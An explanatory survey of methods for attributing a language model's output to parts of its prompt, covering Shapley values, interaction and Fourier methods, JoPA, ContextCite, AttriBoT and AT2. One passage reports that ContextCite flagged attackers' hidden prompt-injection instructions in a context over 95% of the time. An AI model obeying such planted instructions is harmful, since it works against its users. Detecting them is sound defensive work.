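Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on 20 examples from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of each prompt and compared scores only where the model's output stayed the same. They measured how stable the ranking of the parts was, how many of the top five parts stayed in the top five, and how far credit spread over duplicates, which they call Dup-Split:

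| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Top-five overlap (higher is better) | Dup-Split (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Removing or masking parts | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

RISE spread credit over duplicates less than the removal method did but more than attention weights did, although the paper describes it as less sensitive to redundancy than both. Its rankings were also the least stable, which Sengupta and colleagues expected because RISE is designed to move credit away from repeated text. A table in the appendix reports Dup-Split values of only 0.06 to 0.10 for RISE, and the paper does not explain why they are so much lower than 0.50.

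In a second test, which used GPT-2 and 30 examples with overlapping retrieved passages, RISE did better than attention weights but no better than leave-one-out scores. The test measured how much more the answer's log-probability fell after removing the two highest-scoring parts than after removing the two lowest-scoring parts. The difference was 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out scores, with the same spread across examples, and −3.15 for attention weights. RISE and leave-one-out scores also matched to four decimal places on a measure of how credit was split over overlapping passages.

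In another example, the removal method gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, while a lighter version of RISE gave almost none to the question and 27% to the system instruction. The paper treats the removal method's result as a failure, because removing the question disrupts any answer. Studies that keep the question in every run avoid this problem. The experiments are small, use an old model, and leave it unclear whether RISE handles repetition better than the simpler score it resembles.

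### Shapley values for parts of a prompt

Exact Shapley values are practical when a prompt has few parts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* calculates them for each retrieved document and each output token, and describes this as feasible for six documents, which have 64 subsets. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) puts information about several components of a consumer price index, such as energy, into a prompt and calculates a Shapley value for each. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to individual tokens of the context.

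Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran every possible version of a longer prompt. Each version contained the question "3+2=", at most one of seven instructions, and any of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, which makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by dividing the probability of "5" by its probability after the question alone. Because no prompt could contain more than one instruction, they changed the Shapley formula to use only the combinations that could occur.

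They compared the Shapley values with the weights of a linear formula fitted to the same scores. The correlation was 0.969 for Mistral-7B and 0.997 for GPT-OSS-20B, which they took as validation. High correlations are unsurprising here because the two methods make similar calculations. When every combination of examples appears once, an example's weight in the formula is the average difference in score between prompts with and without it. The Shapley value averages the same kind of difference but counts some combinations more than others.

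The two methods still start from different baseline values. The score for the question alone is 1.0 by definition, and a Shapley split starts from that value. The fitted formula starts from 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B, because it is fitted to all the prompts at once and doesn't have to match the score of any single prompt exactly.

Nan and colleagues use Shapley values to produce a new probability instead of explaining an existing one. They prompt a model to state in its text how likely an event is, with and without a factor such as a patient's age, and convert the answers to log-odds. These stated probabilities need not satisfy the efficiency condition, so the contributions need not add up to the model's direct answer. Nan and colleagues treat the sum as a better estimate. In their illustration, the model's direct estimate of a patient's risk of stroke was 0.50, and the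 estimate from the sum was 0.61. They avoid the problem of repeated information by removing overlapping factors before the calculation.

### Prompts that nobody would write

A Shapley value averages over partial prompts, many of which are unlike anything a person would type. The formula gives every size of partial prompt the same total weight. For "Monday" in "The committee meets the day after the Monday briefing", more than half the weight falls on prompts that keep at most four of the other eight words, such as "committee the after". The model's probability of "Tuesday" after such a prompt may have little to do with how it processes the full sentence. Leave-one-out scores use only the full sentence and versions with one word missing.

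Marking the gaps instead of closing them does not solve the problem, because left-to-right models never saw a mask placeholder in pre-training (*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, 2026). Nan and colleagues similarly found that marking missing facts about a patient as "unknown" could by itself make the model overestimate the risk of disease, so they filled the gaps with values from a reference patient.

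Such replacements change what the result means. If the reference patient is 40, the contribution of "age 79" is the effect of being 79 instead of 40. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* similarly notes that replacing one place name with another keeps the sentence plausible but changes what the score means.

The objection is weaker for whole documents, since any subset of them makes an ordinary prompt, but the weighting still matters. With 20 documents, the comparison between the full prompt and the prompt without a given document has a weight of one twentieth in that document's Shapley value. The other nineteen twentieths go to comparisons where at least one other document is also missing, including one twentieth for the comparison where all the others are missing. A document's leave-one-out score measures its effect in the presence of the other nineteen, but the leave-one-out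 scores won't add up to the total effect.

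## Contributions that arise only from combinations

Two identical messages and two sources that only work together get the same Shapley values. Their interaction, a separate number for the pair, differs between the two cases.

### The interaction formula

The interaction of a group S is an alternating sum of the value function over all subsets of S:

I(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

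The complete group counts with a plus sign, groups with one part missing count with a minus sign, groups with two parts missing count with a plus sign, and so on. For two sources this gives

I(A) = v(A) − v(none)

I(B) = v(B) − v(none)

I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

For a single part, the formula gives that part's effect alone, and for the pair it gives the joint effect minus the two separate effects. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that these numbers are also called Möbius coefficients and Harsanyi dividends, the second after John Harsanyi, who used them in 1958 in a theory of bargaining.

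Adding all the interactions to the baseline gives the full score:

v(none) + [v(A) − v(none)] + [v(B) − v(none)] + [v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)] = v(A, B)

Both v(A) and v(B) appear once with each sign, v(none) appears twice with each sign, and only v(A, B) remains. Interactions are therefore an additive split in which groups receive contributions as well as single parts. The same cancellation works for any number of parts and for every partial input:

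v(T) = v(none) + sum of I(S) over all non-empty groups S inside T

The table applies the formula to the committee example, in probability, and to the two cases that the Shapley value can't separate, in bits:

| | Committee example | Identical sources | Sources that only work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(A) | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| I(B) | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| I(A, B) | +0.30 | −3 | +3 |
| Total rise | 0.70 | 3 | 3 |
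| Shapley value of A | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out score of A | 0.60 | 0 | 3 |

Two parts have a positive interaction, or synergy, when together they raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is negative when the parts are redundant, so that together they raise the score by less than that sum. For example, if the input contains two copies of a message, and either copy alone raises the score by 3 bits but both together also raise it by only 3, the interaction is −3 bits, because the separate effects add up to 6.

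Kang and colleagues found both positive and negative interactions between regions of one photograph, which a model that reads images had described as "A dog playing with a basketball". The interactions between the dog and the ball were positive, while those between different parts of the dog were negative, because each part on its own indicated that a dog was there.

For larger groups, the sign is harder to interpret. Three copies of the message have three single effects of +3 bits, three pair interactions of −3 bits and a three-way interaction of +3 bits. The three-way interaction is positive, although the copies are entirely redundant, because it corrects for the pair interactions, which together subtract too much.

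### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the members of its group:

φ(i) = sum over every group S that contains i of I(S) / |S|

For A in the committee example, this is 0.30 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.45. Each of two identical messages gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits, and each of two sources that have an effect only together gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 bits.

The leave-one-out score adds up the same interactions without dividing them among the parts involved, so adding the scores of all parts counts a two-part interaction twice and a three-part interaction three times.

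When a method divides an interaction among individual words, the words' scores can be misleading. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, though neither word is praise. The praise comes from the combination, which a list of interactions shows directly.

### AND and OR interactions

An interaction as defined above follows AND logic, meaning that the model's score includes I(S) only if every part in S is present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. On their own, "green" suggests a colour and "hand" a body part. If the fragment is "beginner", its score should rise mainly when both words are present. I(green, hand) measures that rise, which disappears if either word is masked.

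OR logic suits repeated information because an OR interaction takes effect if at least one member of the group is present. For two copies of a message, a single OR interaction of 3 bits describes every score, while AND logic needs three interactions of +3, +3 and −3 bits. With ten copies, one OR interaction replaces 1,023 AND interactions, each of +3 or −3 bits.

The paper therefore uses both kinds. An input with n parts then has 2ⁿ possible AND interactions and 2ⁿ OR interactions, but only 2ⁿ scores to determine them. Many combinations of AND and OR interactions fit the same scores exactly, so a researcher needs a further rule to choose one. The paper follows an earlier technique that aims for as few large interactions as possible.

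### How few interactions matter

Even a short input has too many interactions to read one by one. One of the paper's multiple-choice questions asks which animal does not lay eggs. The question has nine words and the options have four in total, while the labels around them stay fixed. These thirteen words allow 8,192 masked versions of the input and 16,384 AND and OR interactions.

Most of these interactions are close to zero. The paper scores each masked version by the log-odds of the correct answer and ranks the interactions by size. For the models it tested, the largest 3% or 5% were enough to reproduce the scores of all the masked versions with little error. For the question about eggs, 5% would be about 820 interactions, which is a large reduction but still far too many for a person to use as an explanation.

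Some of the large interactions look like reasons for the answer. For example, the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" had an effect of 0.52, but a trivial rewording of the labels changed it to −0.06.

### An identity and an empirical finding

The theorem that interactions match the scores exactly is true of any function, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that interactions are the model's inference patterns. If the 8,192 scores were random numbers, the interactions would match them just as exactly. The formula rewrites one set of numbers as another without losing information, and it makes no reference to how a model works.

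The interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few are large. This is a real finding, because random scores would almost certainly not produce sparse interactions. The paper cites earlier work that proves sparsity for neural networks. Any such proof must assume something about the network, since sparsity doesn't hold for functions in general.

Sparsity also depends on whether interactions are measured in log-probability or plain probability. Suppose ten sources each double the probability of a fragment, whichever others are present, and together raise it from 0.0005 to 0.512. In log-probability, each source has an interaction of 1 bit, and every group of two or more sources has an interaction of zero. In plain probability, all 1,023 groups, counting single sources as groups, have an interaction of exactly 0.0005.

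The method of masking also affects the interactions. Suppose a marker for missing words lowers the score by 0.5, whether it appears once or many times, because it was rare in the training data. Only the complete input has no marker, so the formula gives an interaction of +0.5 among all the parts. That interaction comes from the marker, and it might disappear if the words were deleted instead.

Another reason for caution is that the search for OR interactions selects a sparse description from many that fit. The result shows that such a description exists, but not that the model calculates its answer that way.

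### Fourier coefficients and noise

Calculating every interaction takes 2ⁿ calls to the model, which is out of reach beyond about 20 parts. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, looks for the large ones without testing every subset. It describes the scores with Fourier coefficients F(T), one for each group T:

F(T) = average over all 2ⁿ inputs S of (−1)^(number of parts that S and T share) × v(S)

For a non-empty group T, F(T) is half the difference between the average score when an even number of the group's parts are present and the average score when an odd number are present. In the committee example, the average score is (0.10 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.45 with neither or both sources and (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30 with exactly one, so F(A, B) is (0.45 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.075.

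A simple formula turns the coefficients back into interactions:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| × sum of F(T) over every group T that contains S

For A and B, this gives 4 × 0.075 = 0.30, as before.

Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because the interaction formula amplifies noise. For ten parts, the formula adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. If each score has an independent error of 0.01, for example from incidental effects of missing words, the error of the interaction is 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32. A Fourier coefficient is an average of the same scores, so its error is 0.01 / √1,024, or about 0.0003. According to Kang and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that searched for sparse interactions directly failed in practice for this reason. SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients, sets the rest to zero and calculates any interactions from the large ones.

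### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX first scores the fragment under 256 masks that have a regular structure. A Fourier transform of these scores produces 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full function is included in exactly one of them. If only a few dozen coefficients are large, many of the sums contain one large coefficient and many small ones. The value of such a sum is close to the large coefficient, but the group that coefficient belongs to is still unknown.

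To identify the group, SPEX picks a set of parts P and, in each of the 256 masks, removes the parts of P that were present and restores those that were missing. This changes the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of parts from P, and leaves F(T) unchanged otherwise. Each repetition therefore shows whether the group contains an odd or even number of the chosen parts.

Suppose there are eight parts and the unknown group has one member. Three repetitions identify it, with P set first to parts 5, 6, 7 and 8, then to parts 3, 4, 7 and 8, and finally to parts 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the sign changes the first and third times but not the second, the member is part 6.

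Identifying a group with several members takes more questions, and the small coefficients in the same sum will make some answers wrong. SPEX takes its questions from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communications. In the experiments, the code could identify groups of up to five parts, and it could tolerate some wrong answers when the group was smaller. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, from 20 for about ten parts to 55 for a thousand or more.

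SPEX does this for three random arrangements of the masks, so two large coefficients that share a sum in one arrangement are probably in separate sums in another. Whenever SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three arrangements. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

The main setting took 21,504 model calls for inputs with 12 to 36 parts, 31,488 for 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 parts. Inputs with up to 14 parts have at most 16,384 subsets, so testing every subset would take fewer calls. With a thousand parts, the number of subsets has more than 300 digits.

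### Accuracy against linear formulas

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with linear formulas, which give each part its own weight and have no terms for groups. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that a formula predicts. R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. For each input, they tested the formulas on 10,000 random maskings.

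The experiments used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, for the questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several encyclopedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a passage.

| Task | Number of parts | R² of SPEX | R² of the best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
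| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SPEX was more accurate in every row, but its lead was smallest on the longest inputs. For the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, and left 29% of the variation unexplained. Scores on short multiple-choice questions were reproduced almost perfectly, but this result does not extend to long texts at this budget.

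Methods that test every group up to a fixed size can match SPEX on short inputs. On HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that tested all groups of up to three sentences scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. With 32 to 63 sentences, only the version limited to pairs was feasible, and it scored 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. Kang and colleagues could not run these methods on inputs with 64 or more parts.

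Estimated Shapley values did much worse than the linear formulas on this measure, with an R² below zero in most length groups. Shapley values are defined to add up to the full score, not to predict the scores of random subsets, so this result isn't a defect in them. Randomly masking a thousand-word text nearly always removes between 450 and 550 words, so R² mostly measures how well a formula predicts the model's response to texts with about half the words missing. It provides little information about how well the formula predicts the response to small changes in the complete text.

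The tests that use human annotations avoid this problem. HotpotQA marks the sentences that a person needs to answer each question. One example has 128 sentences, which can form 341,376 groups of three. The strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found in it was among exactly the three marked sentences.

### The trolley that was heading away

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a model's mistake. They altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people and pulling a lever might strain the reader's muscles. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

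The two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the model's error, according to estimated Shapley values. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model associated this combination with the original dilemma, in which many people think pulling the lever is right.

In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing words with synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answers, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. These results are better evidence than accuracy on random maskings, because the altered prompts are ordinary English. Replacing four other words would show whether the effect depends on which words are replaced or only on how many.

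### ProxySPEX and groups within groups

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by relying on the observation that a group with a large coefficient usually contains smaller groups with large coefficients. For example, if the group "never", "fails" and "impress" has a large coefficient, the pair "never" and "fails" probably does too.

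The direct subset rate measures this pattern among the groups with the k largest coefficients. Removing one member at a time from a group gives a set of smaller groups, and the rate is the share of these that are also among the k largest, averaged over all k groups. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group counts as 1 by definition. Removing the only member of {1} or {2} leaves the empty group, which is among the four, so each of them also counts as 1. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is among the four, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so {1, 3} counts as ½. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½) / 4 = 7/8. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, the rate was consistently above 80%.

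Because of this pattern, a search can build large groups from smaller ones. ProxySPEX scores the fragment under random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction method, to predict those scores. Each tree checks which parts are present. For example, it might check for "never" and then, only in inputs that contain "never", check for "fails". The method adds up the predictions of many trees, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. A known algorithm then converts the trees into exact Fourier coefficients, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

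Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n masks for an input of n parts. For the 98 sentences about Antarctica, the low end of that range would be about 1,300 calls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 calls for a linear formula, and SPEX's main setting used 31,488. A text of 512 words would need 9,216 to 36,864 calls, so scoring long inputs word by word still takes a lot of computation.

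On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, because training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 parts and models of up to 8 billion parameters, ProxySPEX's predictions were on average about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear formula fitted to the same scores. As the number of masks grew, the linear formula soon stopped improving, but ProxySPEX did not.

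Two sources, A and B, that have an effect only together also follow the pattern. A Fourier coefficient averages over the presence and absence of all other parts, and A raises the score in the half of the inputs where B is present. If the pair raises the score by 3 bits, F(A), F(B) and F(A, B) all have a magnitude of 0.75 bits.

A sentence with two negations may not follow the nested pattern. In "It is not true that the committee does not meet on Tuesday", deleting either "not" reverses the meaning, but deleting both restores it. If the score of "Tuesday" is equally high with both words or neither, and equally low with just one, then each word has an average effect of zero and only the pair has a large coefficient. When a tree is built one split at a time, splitting on either word alone does not improve its fit. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do worse on functions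 without the nested pattern.

### JoPA and the most damaging set

Many users only want to know which few words an answer depends on. JoPA, short for Joint Prompt Attribution, searches for them directly. The method first appeared in *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and got its present name in *JoPA* (2025). It looks for the k prompt tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original response:

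maximise p(response | full prompt) − p(response | prompt without the k tokens)

Chang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". When either "doctor" or "patient" is removed, the model can infer it from the other, so both words have low leave-one-out scores, but removing both takes away the subject of the story.

A prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 possible sets of three, so JoPA does not try them all. It calculates the gradient once to estimate how much a very small change to each token would affect the response's probability. The k tokens with the largest gradients form the starting set. JoPA then randomly picks one token in the set and one outside it, favouring large gradients, and swaps them. It keeps the swap if the response becomes less probable, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The search tests only a small share of the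 possible sets, so it may miss the best one.

JoPA returns a set of tokens and one number, the fall in the response's probability when the whole set is missing. This number equals the sum of all interactions that involve at least one member of the set. JoPA does not divide the number among the set's members or assign contributions to other tokens. The set leaves out tokens that made the response less probable.

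The set of k sources whose removal lowers the score most can change completely with k. Suppose source A adds 1 bit to the score, while B and C are copies of a message that adds 3 bits. When k is 1, the set contains only A, because B and C can replace each other. When k is 2, it contains B and C but not A. A ranking by contribution can't change in this way, because its top two sources always include the top one.

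Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, with two models of 7 billion parameters that are now old. They removed three tokens and divided the response's new probability by its original probability, after taking the average per response token. Lower ratios mean that the tokens mattered more:

| Model and dataset | Three random tokens | Highest leave-one-out scores | JoPA |
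|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| Llama 2, news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Llama 2, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.701 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

A small difference per token becomes large over a whole response. Over ten tokens, a per-token ratio of 0.604 reduces the joint probability to about 0.6% of its original value, while a ratio of 0.910 reduces it to 39%.

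JoPA leads in this table partly because its search minimises the same probability that the test measures. The search did not optimise for a second test, in which Chang and colleagues had the models write new responses without the three tokens and compared them with the originals. With Llama 2 on news, a score for overlapping word sequences fell to 0.612 for JoPA and 0.701 for leave-one-out scores, where lower again means a larger change. With Vicuna, the scores were 0.448 and 0.459. JoPA was ahead on every dataset, but for Vicuna its advantage over scoring tokens separately was slight.

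JoPA's reported advantage in running time is much larger, at about 15 seconds per prompt against 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for leave-one-out scores. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Captum software, which they say rebuilds the response token by token for every shortened prompt. Forced scoring needs only one pass per removed token, so an efficient leave-one-out implementation should close much of the gap.

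## Estimating contributions with few model calls

Computing leave-one-out scores for all 98 sentences about Antarctica takes 99 runs of the model. Each run also takes longer as the text grows, so the total work rises roughly with the square of the number of sentences. Exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ runs for n sentences.

Methods that need few model calls rely on patterns in how text affects a model's output. Usually only a few sentences matter, one call can test a whole paragraph, and removing a sentence often affects small models much as it affects large ones. Each method fails when the pattern it relies on doesn't hold. The methods also don't all estimate the same quantity, which makes them harder to compare.

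### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the language model's scores when parts of the input are missing. It has five steps:

1. Take the model's original response and split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability 1/2 and delete the others.
3. Use forced scoring to find the probability of the original response on the shortened input, and convert it to log-odds.
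4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random selections, for example 32 times in all.
5. Fit a linear formula to the results.

The formula is

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the contribution of source i.

The committee example has only four possible inputs, so we can fit the formula to all of them. The weight of A is then its average effect on the log-odds with and without B, (1.79 + 2.77) / 2 = 2.28. The weight of B is 1.30, and b is −2.44. Converted back to probabilities, the predictions are close but not exact, because the formula has no term for the joint effect:

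| Sources present | Actual probability of "Tuesday" | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.76 |

With two sources, these weights equal the Shapley values. With more sources, they generally don't, and they may not add up to v(all) − v(none).

For the text about Antarctica, 32 runs have to determine 98 weights, and infinitely many sets of weights match 32 results exactly. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a standard regression method that minimises

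(sum of squared errors) / (2 × number of runs) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The penalty sets a source's weight to exactly zero unless the source improves the predictions enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fixed λ at 0.01. If only k of the n sources matter, the number of runs needed is roughly k × log n, by a known theorem, so adding irrelevant sentences requires few extra runs. They counted the relevant sources in news summarization and in questions from Natural Questions, treating a source as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sources was often small, even in long contexts.

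The same runs can be used for every sentence of the response, because forced scoring returns the probability of each token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the runs take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. This estimate is probably too high, since each run covers only about half the context and doesn't generate anything.

### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test contributions in two ways. The top-k drop measures whether the highest-ranked sources matter:

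top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the k highest-scoring sources)

The linear datamodeling score measures whether the contributions predict the effects of new ablations. The researcher draws new random subsets of the sources, adds up the contributions of the sources in each, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. A score of 1 means that the sums rank the subsets in the right order, even if their sizes are wrong. The fitted formula for the committee example would score 1 because it ranks the four inputs correctly.

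The main experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. On both tests, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and the similarity between source and response. More runs could improve it further. The reduction in runs was largest on TyDi QA, where the questions are about whole Wikipedia articles, averaging 166 sentences. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama but did poorly with Phi.

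No method can beat leave-one-out scores on the top-1 drop, because these scores directly identify the single source whose removal lowers the probability most. Another method can do better only when several sources are removed at once. The correlation test also suits ContextCite, because its random subsets leave out about half of the sources, as do the subsets used to fit ContextCite.

In a more practical test, ContextCite gave the highest score to attackers' instructions hidden in the context more than 95% of the time. Some of the test sets were small, with 20 handwritten attacks in one and 22 computer-optimised attacks in another. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. However, the model refused even when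 the planted text was removed.

### Where a linear fit fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. The size of the problem follows from the random halving. Let m copies of a message raise the log-odds by 3 if at least one copy is present. A copy makes a difference only in runs where all the others are missing, so without the LASSO penalty its weight is 3 / 2^(m−1):

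| Number of copies | Weight of each copy | Sum of the weights | Shapley value of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

With ten copies, a random selection omits all of them once in 1,024 times. A set of 32 runs has only about a 3% chance of including such a case, and without one it shows no effect of the message. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold back a few runs and check the formula's predictions against them. This catches many errors but not this one, because the held-back runs would also rarely omit all ten copies. The weights are also small when the response needs every one of several sentences. For example, five sentences that raise the log-odds by 3 only when all are present get a weight of 0.19 each.

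Deleting half the text can also change what the rest means. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Half of the runs that keep the third sentence delete the second. Single words depend on each other even more. On DROP, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was lower for words than for sentences. SPEX adds terms for groups of parts, but needs thousands of runs.

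Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP, an established way to estimate Shapley values by fitting the same kind of formula. Kernel SHAP gives more weight to runs in which almost all or almost none of the sources are present. ContextCite, which weights all runs equally, found more influential sources, especially with few runs. This supports using ContextCite to find important sentences, but the test did not measure which method came closer to the true Shapley values.

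### AttriBoT: cheaper leave-one-out scores

The leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one source from the complete text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to estimate this score with less computation.

The simplest method is to reuse earlier calculations. In a left-to-right transformer, the internal vectors at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so removing sentence 60 doesn't change the vectors for the first 59 sentences. Storing these vectors saves about half of the arithmetic and doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times.

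Grouping sentences reduces the number of model runs. AttriBoT first removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from a context containing only those paragraphs. For ten paragraphs of eight sentences each, keeping the best two takes 10 + 16 = 26 removals instead of 80, and the 16 sentence removals use only a fifth of the text. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

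AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family for the scoring. The large model writes the response, and the small one scores that response with and without each source. When the large model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its own scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. A more careful variant uses the small model only to shorten the list of sources, then rescores the remaining ones with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

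Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out scoring, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by how well each method ranked the sources with outlying leave-one-out scores. On three question-answering datasets, AttriBoT was the most accurate method for a given computing time over a wide range of computing times, and ContextCite needed far more computation to match it. This test was close to AttriBoT's own definition of importance, the leave-one-out score. ContextCite estimates a source's average effect when about half of the others are missing, and it did well on a test close to that definition.

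AttriBoT ran 300 times faster with only a 10% drop in ranking accuracy, measured against HotpotQA's human annotations, which don't depend on either definition. The models are from 2024, but the caching argument applies to any left-to-right transformer.

Shortening the context can also introduce an error. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either one barely changes the output's probability, so the leave-one-out score of each copy is near zero. Once AttriBoT discards one paragraph, the output depends on the copy in the other, which then gets a high score. This error may even help someone find the sentence behind an answer.

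*TracLLM* applies grouping repeatedly to search very long contexts. It divides the texts into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones and splits them in half, until every remaining group is a single text. For example, a search through 1,000 passages that scores ten groups and keeps five in each round needs about eight rounds, or 80 group scores. Exact leave-one-out scoring would need 1,001 runs. The search can use different scoring rules. A group's Shapley value takes more runs than its leave-one-out score, but leave-one-out scoring would discard two groups that each contain a copy of the decisive text. For such cases, *TracLLM* proves that every text involved has an exact Shapley value above zero, though estimates from a few runs can still miss one.

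### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite starts over for every new response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which does most of the computation once. It learns to predict the effects of ablation from the attention weights that the model has already calculated. Averaging attention over all heads is unreliable, and some heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words.

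AT2 gives each head one coefficient, θ, and calculates

score of a source = sum over all heads of θ × attention from the response to the source

AT2 adds up the attention over the source's tokens and averages it over the response's tokens. To learn the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples, hid a random half of each input 32 times, and chose the values for which the summed scores correlated best with the actual log-odds. Training took about as much computation as 64,000 passes of the model. A ContextCite-style fit uses at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 responses.

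Scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as a single pass of the model, even if the software has to recalculate the attention weights. On four datasets of questions and news articles, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as fits that used many separate ablations, and clearly better than gradients or averaged attention. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The method also worked for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that test, the sources included sentences from the reasoning.

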